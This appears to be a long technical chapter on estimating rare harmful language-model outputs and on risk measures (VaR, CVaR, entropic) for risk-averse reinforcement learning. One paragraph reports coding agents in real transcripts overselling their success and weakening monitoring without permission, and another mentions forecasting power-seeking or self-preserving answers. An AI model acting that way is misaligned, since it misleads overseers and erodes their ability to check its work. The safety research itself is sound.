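Language models pose a further problem because the set of possible prompts is enormous. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem in tiny models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random tokens from a known distribution and tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The tokens they chose had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

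Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the model choose the target token, then weighted the results. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, can make an estimate without finding such an input. In its main form, it records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in every possible pair, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

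Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because estimation can be easy even when search is practically impossible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. Training a model to minimise an extrapolated estimate might also suppress failures that no search had found, whereas minimising an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary *adversarial training*. The experiment is far from that use because it assumes that the tokens in a prompt are independent and that the whole failure is a single token, while a real disaster might take an agent hundreds of steps.

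In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when its search finds nothing, while extrapolation tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. Their method breaks a rare event into stages. It keeps the internal states closest to the target, generates new states near them and repeats, then multiplies the fractions that survive each round. Six rounds with a survival rate of one in ten would give an estimate of one in a million. This method was more accurate than extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. But if underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they would be in a check for catastrophes, extrapolation's tendency to overestimate can make it the better choice.

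Stages also help in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Temporal difference learning* updates the prediction for one state from the prediction for the next, so it can piece together a rare path from steps that are individually common. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for processes with finitely many states, one version of it needs far less data than averaging over complete runs.

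Other recent work fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's varied responses to it are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights the results to correct for the difference. This needs 5 per cent of the samples that direct counting would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from a less aligned model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards the partial responses that look most informative.

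All the weighted estimates depend on the proposal covering the ways the original model can fail. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal this. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests training a proposal by reinforcement learning, but cautions that most such training is not guaranteed to reach the right distribution. Slower random-walk methods are guaranteed to reach it, but only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

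### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each test prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They found that the highest probability in a test rises as the number of prompts grows, and that its logarithm tends to follow a power law in that number.

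Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ chance of eliciting dangerous instructions and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance and the worst of 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no dangerous instructions.

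The researchers fitted this kind of line to the ten highest probabilities in each test. Most of their experiments used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers as the developer's instructions varied, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

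A deployment can be dangerous even if no single prompt is likely to cause harm. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is 63 per cent. The researchers forecast this combined risk too, again with smaller errors than forecasts based on the bell curve.

Their forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Attackers who adapt to the model would break the first assumption. Evidence supports the second only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking larger ones would cost too much. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the second assumption more accurate by fine-tuning a small model until its worst cases fall closer to a straight line. This improved a measure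 of forecast accuracy by a factor of about three, even after an adjustment for changes in the overall spread of the risks, but it doesn't necessarily make failures rarer.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of bad model replies against real use. Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, have an unreleased model write new replies in past conversations and use the rate of bad replies as the forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company used about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5-series models, and for GPT-5.4 it fixed its forecasts before looking at post-release data. AlgeriaTech reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and in some cases by up to about tenfold.

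This removes much of the guesswork about prompts, provided that next month's users resemble last month's and that the grader recognises bad replies. But the method can still miss rare failures. AlgeriaTech puts the lowest rate it can reliably detect at one in 200,000 messages, which would still mean 5,000 failures in a billion messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a search that tracks how likely each prompt is under a chosen reference distribution. The paper uses this search to find extreme consumption of computing resources in twelve models and estimate its probability. Those estimates are only as realistic as the reference distribution.

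Some agent failures are common enough to appear in ordinary samples. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of sessions. In the public part of the data, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of sessions. At a rate of 1.8 per cent, a random sample of 200 sessions would include at least one case more than 97 per cent of the time. If the agents' training resembled these sessions, it included overselling, and something other than rarity must explain why the behaviour survived.

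## Ways to score a whole distribution: VaR, CVaR and other risk measures

When a disaster occurs in training and is scored accurately, designers can still choose how much weight to give it. Finance and statistics offer several risk measures besides the mean, and they give very different comparisons of Policy A, which always returns 10, and Policy B, which returns −989 in one episode per thousand and 11 in the rest. The formulas below apply to returns, so a higher score is always better.

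### Penalising variance

An old correction, familiar from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952, subtracts a charge for variability:

E[R] − λ · Var(R)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A's variance is 0 and B's is 999, nearly all of it from the disaster. With λ = 0.01, A scores 10 and B scores 0.01.

Squaring ignores whether a return is above or below the mean, though. Suppose Policy C returns 1,010 in one episode per thousand and 10 in the rest. C never does worse than A and has a mean of 11, but its variance is also 999. Its score is therefore 1.01, far below A's, because the formula penalizes its rare high returns.

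For some distributions the choice of measure hardly matters. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio when losses follow a bell curve and investors must earn a set average return, provided that requirement is binding. The measures give different results for lopsided distributions such as B's.

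### Value at risk

VaR_α(R) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

VaR at level α is the return a fraction α of the way through the episodes when they are ordered from worst to best. B's disasters make up only the worst 0.1 per cent of its episodes, so at α = 5 per cent its VaR is 11, which ranks it above A, whose VaR is 10. B would still rank higher if each disaster scored minus a billion, because VaR does not depend on how bad the returns are before the 5 per cent mark.

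VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, think this is a strange number to ask for and that it is more natural to ask for the average loss in those cases, which is CVaR. They call it expected shortfall.

### Conditional value at risk

The worst 5 per cent of B's episodes include all the disasters, which make up 0.1 per cent of episodes, and enough ordinary successes to supply the other 4.9 per cent:

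CVaR = (0.001 × (−989) + 0.049 × 11) / 0.05 = −9

A's CVaR is 10, so A now ranks first by a wide margin.

Acerbi and Tasche's definition always averages exactly the worst fraction α of episodes, splitting a group of tied episodes if necessary. Simpler versions can give different results when many episodes have the same return. For B, averaging every return at or below the VaR includes every episode and gives 10, the ordinary mean, while averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR gives −989. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses the second version for continuous distributions, where the two simpler versions agree, and points to a different formula for discrete ones. The difference could be large with pass-or-fail rewards, because nearly all episodes are tied.

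Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to calculate CVaR without locating the VaR first. Turned round to apply to returns, it is

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[(η − R)₊] / α }

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of η as a target. The formula gives one point of credit for each point of target, then charges 1/α points for each point by which returns fall short on average. Raising the target therefore pays until a fraction α of episodes fall short of it. The best target is the VaR, and the formula's value there is the CVaR. For B at 5 per cent:

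target 10: 10 − 0.999/0.05 = −9.98

target 11: 11 − 1/0.05 = −9

target 12: 12 − 2/0.05 = −28

Developers can estimate the expectation from samples and adjust the target and the policy together, so the formula is a natural starting point for training algorithms.

CVaR also has a *dual* form, which shows what kind of protection it gives:

CVaR_α(R) = min over Q of E_Q[R], where no outcome's probability under Q exceeds 1/α times its real probability

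CVaR is also the lowest average return an opponent could produce by changing the odds, if they can't multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At 5 per cent the limit is 20. The opponent raises B's chance of disaster from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the average becomes 0.02 × (−989) + 0.98 × 11 = −9, as before. A's return never varies, so changing the odds doesn't affect its average. A designer who uses CVaR at 5 per cent is therefore also protected against having underestimated the chance of disaster by a factor of up to 20.

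### The twentyfold limit

Now suppose B's disaster still scores −989 but happens only once in a million episodes. The opponent can raise its probability to 20 in a million, and no further:

CVaR = 11 − 0.00002 × 1,000 = 10.98

B again scores higher than A. CVaR is also an average, taken over fewer episodes, so a rare enough disaster can have little effect on it, just as it can have little effect on the plain mean. The plain mean ranks A above B when the disaster is more common than one in 1,000, and CVaR at 5 per cent does so when it is more common than one in 20,000. For a gamble with a single rare disaster, a designer could get the same score by keeping the mean and multiplying the disaster's shortfall by 20.

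CVaR also trades severity against rarity at the same rate as the mean. The version of B that scores −999,989 once in a million episodes has a CVaR of −9, the same as the original. For A to beat the version with the milder one-in-a-million disaster, α must be below 0.001. At that level, more than 99.9 per cent of episodes have no influence on the score, so estimating it takes a large number of episodes.

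CVaR also stops responding to the chance of disaster once that chance is high enough. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that the CVaR of a loss that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 equals p/α until p reaches α, and 1 after that. B would score −989 with either a 6 or a 60 per cent chance of disaster, because in both cases disasters fill the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Cutting the chance from 50.05 to 50 per cent would therefore gain nothing, while removing B's original 0.1 per cent chance gains 20 points, a pattern of preferences that the independence axiom forbids.

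### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. For scores, where higher is better, they are:

- If one policy does at least as well as another in every possible case, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
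- Doubling every return doubles the score.
- The score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

The last property means that diversification shouldn't create risk. Two gambles will sometimes go wrong at different times, so the risk of holding both should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates this property, while the variance penalty violates the first, as Policy C showed.

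An agent that returns 11 with probability 0.97 and −989 with probability 0.03 has a VaR of 11 at 5 per cent, because disasters happen less than 5 per cent of the time. If a company runs two such agents independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 5.9 per cent, so the VaR of their combined return is 11 − 989 = −978. So two agents that each look safe by VaR can look dangerous together. With CVaR, each agent scores −589 and the pair scores −996, which is better than the sum of their separate scores, −1,178.

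Acerbi and Tasche are writing about bank regulation, where a regulator should be able to assume that a bank holds enough capital if each branch holds enough for its own risks. VaR doesn't guarantee this, so they refuse to call it a risk measure and compare it to a barometer used as a thermometer. Their objection is fair when a company approves AI agents one by one. It has less force when developers train a single policy and never add its returns to those of another. The better objection in that case is that VaR doesn't measure how bad the tail is.

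Shapiro and Li show that a tiny fraction of contaminated data can move CVaR, and a broad class of other coherent measures, by any amount if the bad values are extreme enough. VaR barely changes as long as that fraction is smaller than α, because it ignores the size of extreme values. Shapiro and Li count this in VaR's favour, though they note that some researchers prefer CVaR because it responds to large losses.

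### Weights over the whole line

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst 5 per cent and none to the rest. A *spectral* measure lets the designer draw any weighting curve φ along the line of episodes:

M(R) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

Here q(u) is the return a fraction u of the way up the ranking from worst to best. Acerbi (2001) proves in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that such a measure is coherent exactly when φ is never negative, never rises as outcomes improve, and has an area of 1 under its curve. If φ is flat, the measure is the mean. For CVaR, φ is 1/α over the worst fraction α of outcomes and 0 elsewhere. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on the single point α and none on anything worse, so φ rises as outcomes improve towards α.

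A designer who doesn't want to ignore 95 per cent of episodes can use half the mean plus half the CVaR, which gives B a score of 0.5. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility also fits this framework. With her function r(p) = p², the weight curve is 2(1 − u), so even the rarest disaster gets at most twice the weight it has in the mean.

Not all spectral measures have such a limit. The curve φ(u) = 1/(2√u) rises without bound towards the worst outcomes, but the area under it is still 1. It gives the worst outcome a weight equal to the square root of its probability, so a one-in-a-million disaster counts as if it were one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million version of B scores 10, the same as A, and the original B scores about −20.6. The drawback is that the score depends heavily on the outcomes that samples are least likely to contain.

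### Comparisons without a chosen weight

Sometimes no choice of weights is necessary. Return X has *first-order stochastic dominance* over return Y if

P(X ≤ r) ≤ P(Y ≤ r) for every r

This means that X is no more likely than Y to end up at or below any given threshold. If we line up each one's episodes from worst to best, every point on X's line is then at least as good as the same point on Y's. X therefore does at least as well as Y on every measure in this section except the variance penalty. For example, a version of B with half as many disasters dominates the original.

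Many pairs of policies, including A and B, have no such order. B is more likely to return less than 0, while A is more likely to return less than 10.5. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which uses dominance to train language models, therefore adds up, for each policy, the gaps between the two lines wherever that policy is ahead. A is ahead of B by 999 points over 0.1 per cent of the line, and B is ahead of A by one point over the other 99.9 per cent. Both totals are 0.999, so A and B tie again. The method can break such ties by giving more weight to the gaps at the harmful end, but then someone has to choose the weights again.

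### Exponential utility

The *entropic* risk measure has no fixed limit like CVaR's:

Ent_β(R) = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βR)]

A larger β means more caution. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the formula from expected utility theory. Each return is given a utility that falls off exponentially as returns get worse, and the measure is the guaranteed return whose utility equals the average. Unlike CVaR, this measure is based on an average of rescored outcomes, so a defender of expected utility would not object to it.

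The measure approaches the mean as β shrinks to 0 and the worst possible return as β grows. *Deep Hedging* (2022) notes that for small β the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. That approximation fails for a distribution like B's. With β = 0.01, it gives B a score of about 5, but the exact score is −303.

In the dual form, which *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives for losses, the imaginary opponent can change the odds by any amount but has to pay for it:

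Ent_β(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ P) }

The penalty is the same KL divergence that developers use to keep a language model close to its reference model. The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each return R by an amount proportional to e^(−βR), which is also how RePULSe's target distribution favours bad responses. With β = 0.01, a shortfall of 1,000 points multiplies the odds of B's disaster by about 22,000. Even if the disaster happens only once in a million episodes, B scores 8.8 and ranks below A. If the shortfall doubles to 2,000 points, B's score drops to −608, whereas its CVaR at 5 per cent falls only from 10.98 to 10.96.

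The score is sensitive to β as well as to severity. For the one-in-a-million disaster with the original shortfall, B scores 10.97 at β = 0.005 and beats A, but it scores −298 at β = 0.02. Doubling every return doesn't double the score, so the measure isn't coherent, and changing the units of reward requires a new β. *Deep Hedging* defends this lack of proportionality, arguing that the risk of a financial position should grow faster than its size. A designer of AI systems may agree, but still has to choose β for a reward scale that may have no natural unit.

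Very unlikely outcomes can also dominate the score. At β = 0.01, a one-in-a-billion chance of falling 10,000 points short lowers an otherwise certain 11 to about −7,900. Ordinary testing can't verify a probability that small, so a guess about one bizarre scenario may decide which policy ranks first. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) warns that the exponential can also cause numerical problems. With the same β, a disaster scored at −999,989 puts e to the power of about 10,000 in the formula, which is too large for a computer's standard number format, so programmers have to rearrange the calculation to avoid computing it directly.

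### The worst case

The most cautious measure is the lowest return that has any chance of happening. B scores −989 however rare its disaster is.

| Measure | A | B, disaster once in 1,000 | B, disaster once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10.999 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 10 | 0.01 | 10.989 |
| VaR at 5 per cent | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| CVaR at 5 per cent | 10 | −9 | 10.98 |
| Spectral, φ(u) = 1/(2√u) | 10 | −20.6 | 10 |
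| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 10 | −303 | 8.8 |
| Worst case | 10 | −989 | −989 |

Only the entropic measure and the worst case put A strictly first in both comparisons. But the worst case often gives every option the same score. A language model normally assigns every possible next token some probability, however small, so any model could in principle produce the worst possible response. An agent's actions in the physical world also all score the same if each one, including staying put, carries some minute chance of the worst outcome. If staying put is the only action without that chance, the agent will always stay put.

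### Plans that fall apart halfway

The measures so far score an episode's total return as seen from the start, which is called *static* risk. But a robot or software agent makes many decisions during an episode, and it may assess the remaining risk differently once it has seen how the first steps turned out.

Gagne and Dayan give an example with CVaR at α = 10 per cent. An agent starts on a path that yields a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a fork. At the fork, it can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

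From the start, the plan to play safe at the fork pays 0 in the worst 10 per cent of runs, so its CVaR is 0. The plan to gamble pays −2 in 1 per cent of runs and 1 in another 9 per cent, so its CVaR is

(0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.10 = 0.7

The agent therefore sets out intending to gamble. At the fork, it applies CVaR at 10 per cent to what remains. The worst 10 per cent of the gamble's outcomes are now all −2, against 0 for playing safe, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

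The reversal happens because, seen from the start, the whole fork lies inside the worst 10 per cent, so the original average includes every result of the gamble. At the fork, the same α covers only the worst tenth of those results. Risk measures with this defect are called *time-inconsistent*. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a stranger case, in which a decision maker considers Z riskier than Y today while knowing that Y will look riskier than Z tomorrow, whatever happens.

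One remedy is to change α as events unfold so that the agent keeps to its original plan. At the fork, α would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the agent would gamble after all. The best policy then depends on both the agent's history and its present situation, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes for static risk measures. Changing α in this way can also make an agent bolder after bad luck. In a small grid world, Gagne and Dayan placed a goal with a reward of 3 on the right, an exit with a penalty of 2 on the left and a lava pit with a penalty of 15 along the bottom. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downwards. With α = 0.18, an agent held to its original plan kept heading for the goal even from the row beside the lava, although an agent that began in that row would have headed for the exit. An agent that applied the same α afresh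 at every step turned back after slipping.

Designers who don't want a machine that takes more chances once things have started to go wrong can use *nested* risk. The agent scores the last step first, then treats that score as the outcome of the step before, and so on back to the beginning. At the fork, playing safe scores 0 and the gamble scores −2, so the agent plans from the start to play safe and does so when it gets there.

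Nested CVaR's caution compounds over successive steps, though. In a second version of the example, Gagne and Dayan gave both choices at the fork a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in −5, through three successive steps that each had a probability of 10 per cent. Nested CVaR at 10 per cent treats each of these steps, and the 10 per cent chance of reaching the fork, as certain. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 from the start therefore determines the path's score, and the agent prefers a different path with a guaranteed loss of 4. In the grid world, the nested agent headed for the exit from its first move.

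Nested CVaR therefore applies the limit of 1/α at each step, so over k steps it can multiply an outcome's probability by up to (1/α)^k. If each token in a language model's output counts as a step, nested CVaR comes close to measuring only the worst case. A harmful sequence of ten tokens, each with a 5 per cent chance of following the last, has a probability of about one in ten trillion, but nested CVaR at 5 per cent would treat it as certain.

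No coherent one-step measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes can make the nested score equal the static CVaR. Shapiro and Li report that the nested and static scores can agree only for the mean and the worst case. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, one can construct special measures for the later stages that keep a given policy optimal. Time inconsistency therefore depends partly on how the agent judges the later stages, and the changing α is one way to adjust that judgement.

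If we give up coherence, we can also use the entropic measure. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under a few technical conditions, it is the only measure besides the mean whose step-by-step score matches its score for the whole episode. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) specifies that β must stay constant over time. In the fork example, the runs that miss the fork add the same amount to E[e^(−βR)] under every plan, so they cancel when the agent compares plans. With β = 0.5 the agent plans to gamble and still gambles when it reaches the fork, and with β = 1 it plays safe both times.

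## Training on the worst outcomes: distributional and CVaR methods

After choosing a risk measure, a designer still needs an algorithm that can train a policy on it. Some algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns, and the designer can then apply almost any measure to it. Others sample a batch of episodes, discard the good ones and learn from the rest. Both approaches have trouble with outcomes as rare as Policy B's disaster.

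### Learning a distribution of returns

Many reinforcement learning agents work by predicting an average. For each situation s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the average return still to come, and improves it with the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount factor. Like other temporal difference methods, this one uses its estimate for the next situation in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode.

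In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos replaced the average with the return itself, which is random. Their *distributional Bellman equation* is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γ Z(s′, a′)

where Z is the return still to come and the D means that both sides have the same distribution. Suppose the can-collecting robot goes searching on a low battery. It finds a can with probability 0.9, for a reward of 1, and otherwise needs a rescue, for −3. Either way, the rest of its afternoon is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability. Without discounting, the ordinary equation gives 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6. The distributional equation gives 6 or 8 with probability 0.45 each, and 2 or 4 with probability 0.05 each. The average is still 6.6, but the agent now has a record of the bad afternoons as well.

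A computer can't store every possible distribution exactly, so these methods approximate, and the approximation can leave out a rare disaster. The 2017 agent, C51, is named for the 51 possible returns it allows, which ranged from −10 to 10 in its Atari experiments. A neural network outputs a probability for each one. After each step, the algorithm takes the returns in the predicted distribution for the next situation, multiplies them by the discount factor and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the allowed values, so the algorithm splits each probability between the two nearest values and trains the network to match the resulting distribution.

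C51 records any outcome outside its range as the nearest end of the range. With a range of −20 to 20, it would record Policy B's disaster as −20, and B's average would be 10.97, above A's 10. A range of −1,000 to 1,000 would include the disaster, but the allowed values would be 40 apart, so C51 would represent A's certain 10 as a gamble between 0 and 40.

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues published soon afterwards, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It predicts the return at 200 evenly spaced quantiles, from the worst outcomes to the best, so researchers don't have to choose a range of returns in advance. To find the 5 per cent quantile, for example, the network raises its prediction slightly whenever a sampled return is higher, and lowers it by 19 times as much whenever one is lower. The prediction settles where 5 per cent of returns fall below it.

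The lowest of the 200 points sits 0.25 per cent of the way along the line, and B's disasters take up only the first 0.1 per cent. A network that predicted every point perfectly would therefore predict 11 at all of them. Even its mean would leave out the disasters, which an ordinary agent's mean would include.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the fixed points with a network, IQN, that takes any fraction between 0 and 1 and predicts the return at that position when outcomes are ordered from worst to best. To estimate the mean, the agent averages the predictions for fractions drawn at random between 0 and 1. To act cautiously, it can draw them only from 0 to 0.05, so that the average estimates CVaR at 5 per cent, and choose the action with the highest value. B's disasters fill 2 per cent of that narrower range. The original agent draws 32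 fractions for each decision, so even with a perfect network, about half the time it would draw none that correspond to a disaster and would score B at 11.

### Distributional agents and caution

Most distributional agents make no special use of the tail. C51, for example, chooses the action with the highest mean, as earlier agents did. It became popular because it scored better on Atari games. Predicting a whole distribution seems to help a neural network learn useful features. Clare Lyle, Pablo Samuel Castro and Bellemare proved in 2019 that when an agent stores its values in something simpler than a neural network, such as a table, many versions of distributional learning behave exactly like ordinary learning.

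Agents that do use the tail can show the same time inconsistency as the fork example. IQN's cautious rule applies the same α to the remaining return at every step. Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed in 2022 that training this way can settle on a policy optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

The spread of a learned distribution reflects chance in the environment, not how little the agent knows. After 100 episodes of Policy B, an agent has about a 90 per cent chance of having met no disaster. If it has met none, it would learn to predict 11 with no spread, even though it does not yet know that disasters happen. An agent that has bet on a fair coin a million times knows the odds almost exactly but still predicts a wide spread. Researchers usually call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. They estimate epistemic uncertainty in other ways, such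 as training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient can target CVaR without representing the distribution. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published the standard version in 2015. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) analyses this version and tests it with batches of 400 episodes.

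At α = 5 per cent, an update starts with 400 episodes of the current policy, sorted by return. The 20th-worst return, q, serves as the estimate of VaR. The trainers discard every episode above q and give each of the others a weight equal to its return minus q. They then take a step in the direction

(1/αN) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇log p(τᵢ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

where N is the number of episodes in the batch. The formula follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR, η − E[(η − R)₊]/α. At the best target η, a small change in η has no effect on the score, so the slope depends only on how the policy changes the chances of falling short.

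Every weight is zero or negative, so the policy improves only by making its worst episodes less likely. The further an episode falls below q, the more strongly training discourages it. This method wastes most of the data. At α = 1 per cent, only four episodes in a batch of 400 count, and at 0.1 per cent the trainers would need 20,000 episodes to have 20 that count.

If a model follows Policies A and B half the time each, q in the formula is 10. A's episodes are exactly at q and get no weight, so only disasters affect training, and each one pushes the model away from B. About 82 per cent of batches contain no disaster and produce no change. The model therefore learns slowly, but it becomes more cautious, as a designer would want.

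If the model already follows B more than about 95 per cent of the time, q is 11 instead. A's episodes, which return 10, now fall below q and count as bad. Each gets a weight of −1, and each disaster gets −1,000. On average their effects cancel, so the average gradient is zero, even though switching to A would raise the model's CVaR from −9 to 10. Since no return is above 11, the calculation reduces to comparing the means of A and B, which are equal.

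### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze in which the CVaR gradient fails more dramatically. An agent starts at a random point in the lower half and earns 16 points for reaching a fixed target. It loses 1 point per step, up to a limit of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard demands a toll drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the zone.

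The toll averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points over all crossings, which is small enough that the short path has the higher expected return. CVaR at 5 per cent instead averages only the worst 5 per cent of crossings, which are the quarter of guarded crossings with the highest tolls. If the toll is exponential, tolls in that quarter start at 32 × ln 4, or about 44 points, and average about 76, so the long path is much better by this measure.

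Ordinary policy gradient training correctly learned the short path. The CVaR policy gradient never learned the long path, although its objective favours it. During training the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5 per cent, so the algorithm discarded them all. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. In most updates, the worst episodes were ones in which the agent had met neither the guard nor the target and had used up its 32 points.

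### When the worst returns are all equal

Blindness becomes hard to escape when a policy has a *tail barrier*, meaning that the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. In the maze, as many as 90 per cent of episodes returned −32, so β reached 0.9. At α = 5 per cent, q is also −32. Every episode on the barrier therefore gets a weight of −32 − (−32) = 0, and the algorithm discards the rest. The update is zero, so the policy doesn't change, and the next batch comes from the same distribution.

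Training can get moving again only if a lucky batch contains so few of the worst episodes that q rises above the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

In their example, N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25. About 300 episodes in each batch should beat the barrier, but an escape needs more than 380. The exponent is −32, so the probability of an escape is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches make an escape even less likely, because the share of episodes that beat the barrier stays closer to the expected 75%.

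Other common fixes didn't help in the maze either. The optimiser, Adam, carries some momentum from earlier updates, but not enough to get the agent over the barrier. Starting from a policy trained on the mean only encouraged the short path.

The proof depends on exact ties, but these are common with pass-or-fail rewards. If a language model fails a quarter of its problems, the worst 5 per cent of its returns are all zeros, so the CVaR gradient is zero. Including a KL penalty in the return would break the ties, but only by ranking equally wrong answers by how far they had drifted from the reference model.

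### Adding caution gradually

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts by training on the mean (α = 1) and lowers α steadily until it reaches the target level 80 per cent of the way through training. Successful episodes therefore influence the policy early on. This schedule wasn't enough by itself in the maze, because a less cautious objective favours the short path, and the agent settled on it.

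CeSoR therefore also makes hard conditions more common. After each batch in the maze, it shifts the probability of a guard and the average toll towards the values that occurred in the worst episodes. A fifth of each batch keeps the natural settings, in case the hard conditions change as the agent learns. Importance weights correct for the extra guards. With this sampling but without the gradual schedule, training still ignored successful episodes. With both changes, the agent learned the long path.

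The sampling changed what the agent learned, even though exact importance weights would cancel its effect on the average update. Part of the benefit is a less noisy gradient. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst 5 per cent would cut the gradient's variance at least twentyfold, although a real sampler only approximates that. They also limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which may give the hardest episodes more influence than their natural frequency justifies.

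CeSoR also did well in a driving simulator, where the agent had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver braked hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. With α = 1 per cent, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the other methods', and it had none of the rare collisions seen with ordinary training. The plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than ordinary training. In a third task, allocating servers to users' requests, the plain CVaR gradient ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand peaked.

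These policies were tiny, with at most 32 neurons in their middle layer. The method also needs engineers who can control the training conditions and know which ones to vary. Greenberg and colleagues say that distributional algorithms for CVaR have similar limitations.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the gradual schedule for language models and called the result RA-RLHF. They begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that good responses are common from the start. Each iteration produces 128 responses, and for the first 30 iterations the algorithm trains on all of them. It then drops more and more of the best responses until, 95 per cent of the way through training, it keeps only the worst fraction α.

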